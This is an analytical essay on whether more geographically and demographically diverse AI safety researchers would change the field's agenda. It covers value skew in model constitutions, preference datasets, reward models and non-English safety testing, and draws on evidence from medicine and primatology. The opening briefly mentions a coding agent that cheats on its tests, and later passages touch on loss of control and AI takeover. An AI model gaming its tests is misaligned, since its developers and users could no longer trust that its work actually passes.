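Technical alignment problems can matter in China even if research on them there is imitative. A Chinese company whose coding agent cheats on its tests has a commercial reason to fix the problem, whatever Americans think. AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's work on this problem in October 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese safety work to both international discussions and domestic priorities. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) also points out that people can choose the same technique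 for different reasons. One government might fund interpretability to find hidden goals and another to find politically unwelcome ideas.

People who agree that a problem exists can still disagree about how much effort it deserves. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026 the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged the same risk. Remedies differ too. Americans tend to ask what anyone could do with a model that is free to download, while Chinese rules apply to the services that companies build with it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns of an "imagined convergence" between the two countries. The Chinese word for safety also means security, which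 makes it easy to overestimate how much the two countries agree.

There is much less evidence about Japan and India. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), including one from Japan's AI Safety Institute, one from India's IT ministry, and Zhi-Xuan. Their shared priorities include loss of control, fake sexual images and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. But the organisers were looking for common ground, so the document is a poor guide to what Japanese or Indian researchers would have chosen on their own.

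Labenz also asked repeatedly whether anyone in China was working on a Confucian approach to alignment, but found nobody. "We're all engineers," one professor told him. "None of us really studied philosophy." A lab that replaced half its American engineers with Chinese ones might therefore keep much the same technical agenda. A lab that wanted to find out whether Confucian ethics has anything to add would do better to hire people who had studied it, wherever they came from.

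## Western and English-language assumptions in values, data and tests

To give an AI model its values, developers write principles for it, ask people which of its answers they prefer, train a reward model on those choices, and test the result for safety. At each step, the people involved can pass on assumptions that most of the model's users don't share.

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned that most findings about human psychology came from a small part of humanity, which they called WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. A researcher who studies only American students may mistake an American habit for human nature. Research on computing has the same weakness. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites a finding that 84% of papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in AI, focused on Western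 populations.

### The written principles

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values. Its listed authors are five named people, several Claude models and "many other contributors". According to a comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the text covers privacy, equal treatment and the rule of law but never uses the term "human rights". The 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries from several continents supported.

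Companies have also asked the public what principles their models should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for training a model on principles written by members of the public. About 1,000 people, all American, took part in the first trial. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the trial showed public participation is feasible, but argues that public institutions, rather than companies, should have authority over such principles.

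OpenAI tried a more international version with *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document of principles, and the people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

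The 80% figure is weak evidence that people worldwide endorse OpenAI's principles. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, all of them had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The company also focused on changes with broad agreement and left cultural divides for later research, although who takes part matters most in those cases.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, though the discussions were about life with AI in general rather than the rules for one model. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with publicly owned models let their citizens draft, test and revise a national constitution for those models.

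### Whose preferences developers collect

Outsiders know little about the people who compare answers for AI companies, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of these judgements come from a very small pool, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Public datasets are easier to examine. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare two older ones with Community Alignment, which they built at Meta:

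| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Comparisons not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic, 2022) | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

The raters for Community Alignment came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A dataset in many languages can still draw on an unusual group. *CARE* (2025) collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but most were international college students, who may have more in common with one another than with older people from their own countries.

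Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries about everyday requests, such as travel tips and help with writing. For most requests, the answers leaned towards secular or traditional values, or towards self-expression or physical and economic security. People within each country differed widely in which answers they liked. When the team gave the requests to 21 models in English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of the people's scores.

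When a model wrote four answers to one request, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time. A devout rater in Brazil who sees four secular answers has to pick a secular one, and the dataset records it as her preference. Recruiting more people like her achieves little unless the answers vary too. Asking the model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional-leaning answer from 15% to 60%. Training could then teach a model traditional values, which it had mostly failed to do before. An AI judge made the choices in that training experiment, so it isolates the effect of varied answers and doesn't measure how consistently real raters would choose.

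### What one reward model learns from two groups

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." The chatbot can offer secular or religious comfort. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the raters and always chooses the secular answer, while group B, the other 20%, always chooses the religious one.

Under the formula in the section on disciplines, which gives each answer one score for everybody, the scores fit these choices best when the secular answer gets ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, points more than the religious one. If the chatbot gave both answers equally often before training, the results depend on the strength of the training, β:

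| β | Chance of the secular answer | Users who get the answer they prefer, if 80% are from A | The same, if only 20% are from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 21% |

Stronger training almost eliminates the religious answer. Most users then get the answer they prefer if they resemble the raters, but most don't if the company hired its raters in one country and sells the chatbot in another. Hiring raters in proportion to users would fix that mismatch, but Group A would then be in the minority and lose its preferred answer instead.

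The single score also doesn't show the split between the groups, since undecided raters who each chose the secular answer 80% of the time would produce the same score. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends publishing each rater's choices in datasets, so that researchers can model the disagreement instead of losing it in an average.

Quality checks can also remove disagreement that reflects different values. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a multilingual dataset, three to five people rated each item, and the team dropped the item if even the three closest ratings differed by more than two points. Suppose raters within groups A and B agree with each other, but the two groups' ratings differ by more than two points. An item rated by four people from A and one from B stays, because the three closest ratings all come from A, while an item rated by two from A and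 one from B is dropped. The rule is sensible in that large disagreements can mean someone misread the task, but it doesn't distinguish careless raters from those with different values.

A reward model can do better when the request contains a clue about the user, such as a mention of their church, but using such clues can also reproduce stereotypes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a current reward model by changing only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt. The model systematically gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. That alone may do little harm, because some training methods only compare answers to the same prompt. However, it also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the person's race or gender, which encourages a chatbot to treat people differently. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*,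 similarly found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Describing the target group in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

### Comparing a model with a country

Researchers usually measure skew in a finished model by giving it questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, divorce and obedience. If the model rates how justifiable divorce is at 8 out of 10 and a country's average is 4, the gap is 4 points. Repeating this over many questions shows which countries the model's answers resemble most.

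The first studies of this kind mostly covered models that are now obsolete. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues used American opinion polls and found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, according to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. In 2024 Tao and colleagues found that five versions of GPT all resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country improved the match for 71 to 81% of countries.

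In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave 55 survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, a model older than the 2026 constitution. Its answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with those of Libya (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer was higher or lower than all 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

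This result is less extreme than it sounds. A national average can reach 10 only if everyone in the country answers 10, so one Dutch person who answered 10 would also be "beyond" every country. Pourdavood also chose the questions on which countries disagree most. The finding that Claude resembles northern Europe more than Libya is stronger because it rests on the pattern across all the answers. A fairer test of extremity would compare a model with the whole spread of answers in a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sets out to do this for four recent models and 13 language-country pairs.

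People seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so other researchers examine the advice it gives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should move abroad, framed for users in ten countries. Two AI judges scored 840 responses from 1 (put the group first) to 5 (put the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers.

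Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to old stereotypes in the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that Japan had the highest survey score of the ten countries, so advice that scored the same for every country would tend to fall below it. The scores are also rough, because the study compares advice about arranged marriage with a survey question about divorce, and the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). The average gap of 0.76 could partly reflect differences between the two scales, though this explains less convincingly why the gap was so much larger in Nigeria than elsewhere.

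GPT-5.4 and Claude had almost the same average gap, 0.92 and 0.89, although their developers use different written principles. Pourdavood suspects that Claude's constitution pushes it to extremes with instructions such as choosing the least discriminatory answer. But the similar gaps suggest that something the two companies share, such as their training text, matters more than their written principles.

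A model's manner can vary with language even when its positions don't. Pourdavood found that naming the user's country had a negligible effect on the values implied by Claude's advice. But Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages and found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic doesn't know what in the training data causes this. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the study's four scales capture only about 15% of the variation, and that another Claude model labelled the conversations.

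### The case against matching local majorities

A gap between a model's answers and a country's average views is not always an error. The topic with the largest gap in Jeripity Venkata's study, at 1.85 points, was women's careers after marriage. Closing that gap would mean advising more women to put their careers second because their neighbours think they should. National averages also hide the people who disagree, who are often the ones who most need advice from outside the family.

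Zhou and colleagues tested this worry on five older models, using survey questions about stereotypes, trust and immigration. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers least resembled those of people in WEIRD countries, were 2 to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some models agreed, for example, that "a husband should always know where his wife is". AI judges checked the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa, so the standard wasn't only Western. But BLOOM and GPT-4 differ in much more than culture, and a less capable model may agree with a bad statement for reasons unrelated to culture.

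Writing principles by vote doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a public constitution also involves a kind of majority rule, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes. A separate constitution for each country would protect small countries from large ones, but not minorities within each country.

A model can take account of a user's situation without adopting the majority's opinion. A gay student in a country that punishes homosexuality needs to know the legal risks before he tells anyone, and advice written for a student in Amsterdam could put him in danger. The model can still tell both students that there is nothing wrong with them. In other cases, such as offering religious comfort to a grieving believer, nobody's rights are at stake and adapting to the user is better service. Surveys that score a model only on its opinions don't measure how well it adapts to a user's situation.

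### Safety tests outside English

Most safety testing happens in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 (78.5%) were in English only. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) describes a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 publications, which found that the gap between English and other languages was widening and that even widely used non-English languages received little attention.

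*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that English dominated benchmarks, alignment methods and research on attacks, even though the review excluded English-only studies. It also excluded papers not written in English, so it may have missed work published in languages such as Chinese. The imbalance matters because safeguards can be weaker in less widely used languages.

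Governments have begun to test models together. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a first trial in November 2024, which *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) presents as a proof of concept. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which focused on language. It produced 6,000 newly translated prompts and tested two open models in ten languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

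The organisers mainly wanted to improve the methods, so the exercise provides little evidence about how safe today's models are. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, identifies the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old. It reports that translations were imperfect, grading was inherently subjective, and automatic grading had limits. These are serious problems for anyone who hopes to translate an English test and have another AI model grade the answers.

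Even a perfect translation keeps the original author's idea of what is dangerous, so a question about American gun shops is still about American gun shops in Swahili. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* mentions another approach, which Singapore tried in late 2024. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four models, using English and regional languages. People who live with a stereotype can recognise versions of it that a translator would not think to include.

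### Who the researchers are, or what they have to work with

The nationality of a model's developers does not seem to determine its values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires on morality to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, this lean was about ten times as large as the difference made by the developer's country. Writing in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly.

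The causes are uncertain because companies keep their training data secret. One possible cause is that about half of the text on the web is in English. Another is that Chinese developers use training methods that American companies introduced. Some may also train on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. In that case, the preferences of a few American raters could end up in a Chinese product.

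Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked two American and two Chinese models about 281 statements from a debating website and found that each pair followed the cultural pattern of its own country. For example, the American models tended to agree that governments should ban unpaid internships, and the Chinese models tended to disagree. But the main comparison used only statements on which the two pairs differed, so it can show the direction of the differences but not how much the models have in common. Both studies could be right if the models mostly share an American outlook and differ a little in the direction of their home countries.

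The easy availability of English data therefore explains much of the skew in models' values, and a more international team training on the same text would probably produce models with most of the same skew. Money also matters. When Meta paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, its researchers produced a far more multilingual dataset than the earlier ones, even though they worked at a Western company.

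The shortage of data explains the gap in safety tests less well. It may explain the neglect of languages with little written text, but Yong and colleagues found that researchers also neglect languages with plenty of text and many paying customers. Researchers may stick to English because reviewers know the English benchmarks, because their employers sell mainly to English speakers, or because they can't judge an answer in Hindi themselves. Only the last reason depends directly on who the researchers are, and a team could solve it by hiring one Hindi speaker with a say in what the team tests.

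## Evidence from other sciences that researchers' backgrounds change what is studied

AI safety is too young for anyone to have tracked over decades whether its agenda changes as different people join. Older sciences offer better evidence because researchers can compare what men and women, or Black and white scientists, have studied across millions of papers and patents. The largest comparisons show a clear link between scientists' backgrounds and their topics, and a few smaller studies come close to showing that background affects which topics scientists choose.

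### Women's health

For a long time medical researchers studied mostly male patients and male laboratory animals, even for diseases that affect both sexes. In 2017 Nielsen and colleagues examined 1.5 million medical papers and found that those with women authors were more likely to consider sex and gender in their analysis. This correlation doesn't show that adding a woman to a team changes its research, because women who want to study sex differences may join teams that already do.

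Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used software to classify the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010, a total of 441,504 according to The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021) reports that the figure was 18% for teams made up mostly of women. These differences are relative, so if 10% of the patents from all-male teams focused on women's health, 13.5% of those from all-female teams would.

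The researchers estimated that there would have been about 6,500 more inventions for women if there had been no shortage of female inventors. The estimate assumes that the additional women would have chosen the same topics as the women who did get patents. Employers may also have assigned women to projects on women's health, in which case the patents partly reflect managers' choices. The link between female inventors and inventions for women held across decades and research areas, so it isn't simply due to women working in gynaecology.

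The difference extends to diseases that both sexes get. According to McGill University's *Patently harmful*, female inventors were more likely to adapt treatments for heart attacks, diabetes and strokes to women's needs. They were also more likely to test whether an invention affected men and women differently.

### Race, topics and grants

Race shows a similar pattern. Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, studied 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 by 1.6 million US first authors. They had no record of anyone's race, so they estimated it from census data on surnames. If 70% of people with a surname are Black and 30% are white, an article by someone with that name counts as 0.7 of an article by a Black author and 0.3 of one by a white author. This mixes the groups together, so their topics probably look more alike than they are.

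Black authors wrote more than their share of articles on racial discrimination and health disparities, and Latino authors wrote more than theirs on immigration. Women's share of authors was highest on pregnancy, nursing and gender-based violence. White authors were spread more evenly across topics, partly because they made up most of the sample.

Kozlowski and colleagues then estimated how much more research there would have been on some topics if authors over the previous 40 years had matched the US population of 2010:

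| Topic | Additional articles |
|---|---|
| Public health | 29% |
| Gender-based violence | 26% |
| Gynaecology | 25% |
| Gerontology | 25% |
| Immigrants and minorities | 20% |
| Mental health | 18% |

They call this estimate coarse. Like the estimate of missing inventions, it depends on new researchers resembling the existing ones from the same group. The first Black scientists in a department may be unusually committed to studying racial disparities, or their colleagues may expect them to do so. Later arrivals might feel freer to study something else.

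Newcomers can also have new ideas that other researchers take up less often. In 2020 Hofstra and colleagues examined about 1.2 million US doctorates awarded between 1977 and 2015. They used software to find when a dissertation first connected two topics, then counted how often later researchers made the same connection. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, women and people of colour made more new connections, but other researchers used theirs less. Women's odds of becoming faculty were about 5% lower, and those of under-represented minorities were 25% lower.

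The measure doesn't distinguish whether other researchers ignored these connections out of prejudice or because the connections were less useful. Mixed teams also don't always produce novel work. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* cites earlier findings that international teams tend to do more conventional work, perhaps because risky ideas are harder to agree on across distance and language.

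Funding decisions can also hold back newcomers' topics. Between 2000 and 2006, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 17.1% of new applications for its standard research grant from Black scientists and 29.3% of those from white scientists, according to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*. In 2019 Hoppe and colleagues found that topic choice accounted for more than a fifth of the gap, but not most of it. Black applicants more often proposed research on subjects such as community health, which had lower award rates.

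A 2021 reanalysis, *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, whose first author had worked on the 2019 study, pointed to the way NIH divides its budget rather than to reviewers' bias against those topics. NIH sends each application to one of 24 institutes and centres, and some can afford to fund a much larger share than others. For example, one institute might fund 25% of its applications and another 10%, with fair reviewers at both. If 60% of Black applicants' proposals went to the second institute but only 30% of white applicants' did, Black applicants would have a success rate of 16% and white applicants 20.5%. A field could therefore recruit people with different interests, judge their work fairly, and still give their topics less money.

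### Universities that began to admit women

All these studies compare people who chose their own careers, so they can't show what happens to a field when its membership changes. *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* (Truffa and Wong, 2024) comes closer by studying 76 all-male American universities that began admitting women between 1960 and 1990. Most did so for financial reasons. Applications were falling because many of the best male students no longer wanted to attend a college without women. Yale's president told alumni in 1967 that the real concern was "what can women do for Yale". These motives strengthen the study because they make it less likely that professors who already wanted to study women pushed for the change.

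Truffa and Wong searched the titles and abstracts of the universities' papers for words such as "female" and "mother". They compared each university before and after it began admitting women with universities that made the change in other years, which removes the effect of influences common to all of them, such as the women's movement. Three to six years after a university admitted women, its researchers were publishing 44% more gender-related papers than they otherwise would have. Truffa and Wong reported the same figure when they published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. Before the change, about 3% of papers in the relevant fields were gender-related, so the increase raised the share to a little over 4%.

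Much of the increase came from men who already worked there. Researchers who had joined before the change, most of them men, wrote 57% more gender-related papers. The higher share of women among researchers explained only 6% of the overall effect. Professors began teaching more courses on gender, and researchers wrote more papers with female colleagues.

Some of the new papers may not reflect new interests. In psychology, where researchers often run experiments on their own students, the increase was concentrated in experimental work. A psychologist who had only male students to test in 1965 could compare the sexes in 1975 without having become more interested in studying women. Research assistants read a sample of 540 papers that software had classified as gender-related. They judged that 66% were about gender, 29% merely included a comparison between the sexes, as in a study of how tobacco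 smoke affects men's and women's breathing, and the rest were misclassified.

The main sample also excludes mathematics and computer science, where papers about gender were rare. The results held when Truffa and Wong added those fields, but that shows little about how women's arrival affected research on algorithms or proofs.

Contact with different people seems to affect inventors as well. In *Social push and the direction of innovation*, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025) show with American and Finnish data that innovators tend to make products for customers of their own sex, age and class. For example, people from rich families are less likely to start firms in necessity industries such as food, and more likely to do so in luxury industries such as finance. In the 2023 draft, Einiö and colleagues reported that the link between inventors' and customers' sex stayed the same over 25 years, while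 the share of women among patent inventors rose by 30%. This is some evidence against the idea that later arrivals choose differently from pioneers.

The draft also tested whether social experience was the cause, using chance differences in who studied together in Finland. Entrepreneurs who had more classmates from poorer families were more likely to found a firm that sold necessities, though they earned no more as a result. An earlier version, presented at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), found a similar effect using the army's assignment of conscripts to dormitories. The causal evidence now appears in a separate working paper, *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (2025). This evidence is about people choosing what to sell, whereas scientists choosing what to study have to satisfy colleagues and funders instead of customers.

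### The female baboons

Primatology, the study of monkeys, apes and their relatives, is a well-known example of a field whose conclusions changed after women joined it. In *Raising Darwin's Consciousness*, Hrdy (1990) describes how early field researchers made the mistake of mostly watching adult males, which were larger, louder and easier to tell apart than females. They described savanna baboons as living under a hierarchy of males that competed for females. Hrdy, a primatologist, points out how closely this resembled the American universities and corporations of the time.

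The account lasted more than twenty years, until researchers began to follow females as individuals. Female baboons stay in the troop they were born in, while males move to another every four or five years. A female's rank depends largely on her mother's, so the female hierarchy can last for generations. Barbara Smuts recorded females throughout their reproductive cycles, instead of only when they were in heat. She found that each female stayed close to one or two particular males even while pregnant or nursing, and that those males helped protect her infant.

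Biologists had overlooked how often females mate with several males, partly because of an accepted theory. Hrdy (1986), in *Empathy, Polyandry, and the Myth of the Coy Female*, traces part of the problem to 64 experiments on fruit flies that the geneticist Angus Bateman published in 1948, in which 21% of males but only 4% of females had no offspring. Bateman concluded that in almost all species, males gain by mating as often as they can, while females gain little from mating more than once or twice. Biologists accepted this for three decades, although published studies already contradicted it. A lioness in heat, for example, may mate 100 times a day with several partners. Primatologists had also reported that female baboons approached one male after another, but a student could hardly build a career on studying behaviour that the theory ruled out.

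Hrdy's experience suggests that being a woman wasn't enough to see past the theory. When she first watched a female langur monkey leave her group to approach strange males, the behaviour seemed "strange and incomprehensible to my Harvard-trained eyes". But she thinks women's empathy with female animals was critical in getting primatologists to take such behaviour seriously. Donna Haraway went further in a chapter of Bleier's *Feminist Approaches to Science* (1988), calling primatology "the scene of a feminist scientific revolution".

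But new theories and methods arrived at about the same time as the women. Sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by natural selection, provided the basis for a new view of mothers, according to *I, Primate* (Wilson, 2002), a review of two books on the subject. If every animal behaves as though it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, a female's strategies need explaining as much as a male's. Yet sociobiologists had also spread Bateman's mistake, through an influential 1972 essay by Robert Trivers, so the theory alone can't explain the new view.

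*My path to primatology* (Fedigan, 2022), a memoir by another leading primatologist, suggests that methods mattered too. Around 1970, Fedigan was teaching an evening class about male-dominated baboons while spending her days with vervet monkeys, whose females would threaten even the top male. In 1972 she began studying 150 Japanese macaques on a ranch in Texas. A Japanese primatologist, Tetsuzo Mano, spent five months teaching her to recognise each animal and explaining how female family lines organised the group. His colleagues gave her 18 years of records on the animals' lives and ranks. Mano was a man, and he understood the importance of females because his research tradition followed individual animals for years.

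Fedigan treated women's effect on the field as an open question. In 1996 she and Shirley Strum organised a symposium at which primatologists and people who study science tried to weigh women's growing numbers against changes in theory, method and society, according to the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Changing Images of Primate Societies*. These changes happened together, so we can't separate their effects by looking at the history of one field. The field may also have influenced how many women joined it. Women now make up between half and 60% of primatologists, and The Persistent describes how many followed the example of earlier women such as Jane Goodall.

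The Japanese records suggest that researchers could discover the importance of females without women in their field. But the records also support the broader claim that who works in a field affects what its researchers notice, because an American researcher learned to see the group differently from someone with different training. This is closer to the argument for bringing social scientists into AI safety than to the one for balancing the sexes.

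### What would carry over to AI safety

In most of these studies, newcomers drew attention to problems that affected people like themselves. Some harms from AI fit this pattern. A field with more former content moderators, or more speakers of languages that safety tests cover poorly, would probably do more research on the harms those groups face. But extinction would affect everyone, so the studies give no reason to expect women and men to rate that danger differently. A more varied field might still do less work on extinction if the field's size stayed fixed, because more research on other harms would leave fewer people to study it.

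Even when a danger threatens everyone, some people can notice aspects of it that others miss, as the research on heart attacks found. A researcher from a country with few hospitals might ask how a pathogen designed with AI would spread there, while her colleagues work on stopping models from giving instructions for making it. Researchers who have lived under a dictator might be drawn to studying power concentration, as women were to women's health, but none of these studies measured political experience, so this is only an analogy.

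Primatologists could also observe their subjects directly, so anyone who doubted that female rank mattered could learn to recognise the females and watch. Hrdy was struck by how little resistance the new research met, and described "a small stampede" to study females' strategies. She worried that researchers would replace the old stereotype with a new one of females as naturally cooperative and nurturing. AI safety researchers can settle some disputes in a similar way, for example by testing whether a model's safeguards fail in Swahili. But there is no superintelligence to observe, so a newcomer who thinks her colleagues have misjudged the chance of an AI takeover can criticise their assumptions but can't test them by direct observation.

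To redirect research, newcomers also need to arrive with different interests and meet the people who choose the projects. A mentoring fellowship such as MATS is a good way to meet them, and if mentors respond as the American professors did, some would change their own research as a result. But unlike Princeton, which didn't choose its first female undergraduates for their interest in the professors' research, MATS prefers applicants who match the projects on offer, and this may screen out people with different interests.

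The size of the change probably matters too. At the universities Truffa and Wong studied, women rose from 7% of graduates to 28% within a few years. Women already made up 28% of the applicants who met the mentors' standard at MATS in summer 2026, and the university study does not show what a further rise to 50% would do. AI safety's regional imbalance is closer to the gender imbalance at those universities before they admitted women, since only about 9% of the safety and ethics researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey worked outside North America and Europe. Recruiting from Africa, Asia and Latin America would therefore be closer to the change Truffa and Wong measured, though they measured the effect of gender, not nationality.

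Even then, the effect might be modest. In Silva and Oduro's sample, a 44% increase like the one at the universities would raise the number of safety papers that mention race from 8 to about 12.

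## Do members' backgrounds predict their priorities?

The evidence within AI safety comes from a few surveys, which mostly record what people think rather than what they go on to study. Men and women in these surveys differ somewhat in their priorities, but beliefs about AI seem to predict priorities at least as well as gender does. The evidence about nationality is limited.

### Alignment researchers and applicants

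The most direct evidence comes from a survey that Berg and colleagues ran for the company AE Studio in 2024. They posted it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and about 125 alignment researchers responded. Men outnumbered women almost nine to one. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them. They were also slightly less likely to think the work requires a background in a subject such as computer science or physics, and more likely to want other disciplines involved.

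The differences between men and women are only suggestive, because men outnumbered women nine to one and only 12 or 13 respondents were women. If half of 12 women agree with a statement, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points, and one woman changing her answer would move the figure by 8 points.

Over 55% of all respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, so at least half of the men must have agreed, even if every woman did.

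Respondents also answered questionnaires about their personality and moral values, and their answers predicted their views on alignment better than chance. How much people valued liberty was the most useful predictor of their views on pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Moral outlook may therefore matter as much as demography, but with so many questions and so few people, some of the links are probably coincidences. Others are real but small. For example, people who were more impatient about money were keener on theoretical research, but the correlation was 0.19, so impatience accounts for less than 4% of the variation in that preference.

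One reader who quit the survey partway through suspected that it had mainly attracted junior people with spare time. The team replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This answers the complaint about inexperience well, but it doesn't show that researchers who read the two forums think like those who don't.

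MATS compared research interests by gender in a larger sample of people trying to enter the field. The sample was 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who had given their gender. Interest in interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. Interest in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, also skewed towards women.

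Training may explain much of this. MATS pointed out that about 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men, while about 60% of those in the humanities are women. The interest in cooperative AI is harder to explain this way, though it fits the AE Studio respondents' views on coexistence.

### AI researchers by gender and region

Surveys of the wider AI field include enough women for firmer comparisons. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked authors of AI papers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 18% were women. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), though 92% of women named something else. Roughly 670 women and 3,000 men answered the question, so the gap between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

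Beliefs about the future of AI made a similar difference. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most things people can) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Few respondents overall named existential risk (3.4%) or power concentration (3.9%).

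Men and women differ more in their general optimism. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American experts. In the survey, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Women were also more likely to think that the people who design AI do a poor job of taking women's views into account (64%, compared with 31% of men).

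Only 12% of the people Pew tried to reach responded. Pew recruited from conferences on fairness and ethics as well as technical and business ones. If more of the women came from the ethics conferences, part of the gap between men and women would reflect their field rather than their gender. Pessimism also doesn't determine what someone studies, since a researcher who expects AI to do harm could work on biased hiring software or on AI takeover.

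There is less evidence about region. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers based in Britain and the rest, but that is little evidence about researchers in Kenya or India. The older *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* used a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Those who took their first degree in North America were more likely to see a serious chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI than those who studied in Europe or Asia. One possible reason is that they had heard the arguments earlier. If the difference still holds, a more international field might worry less about extinction.

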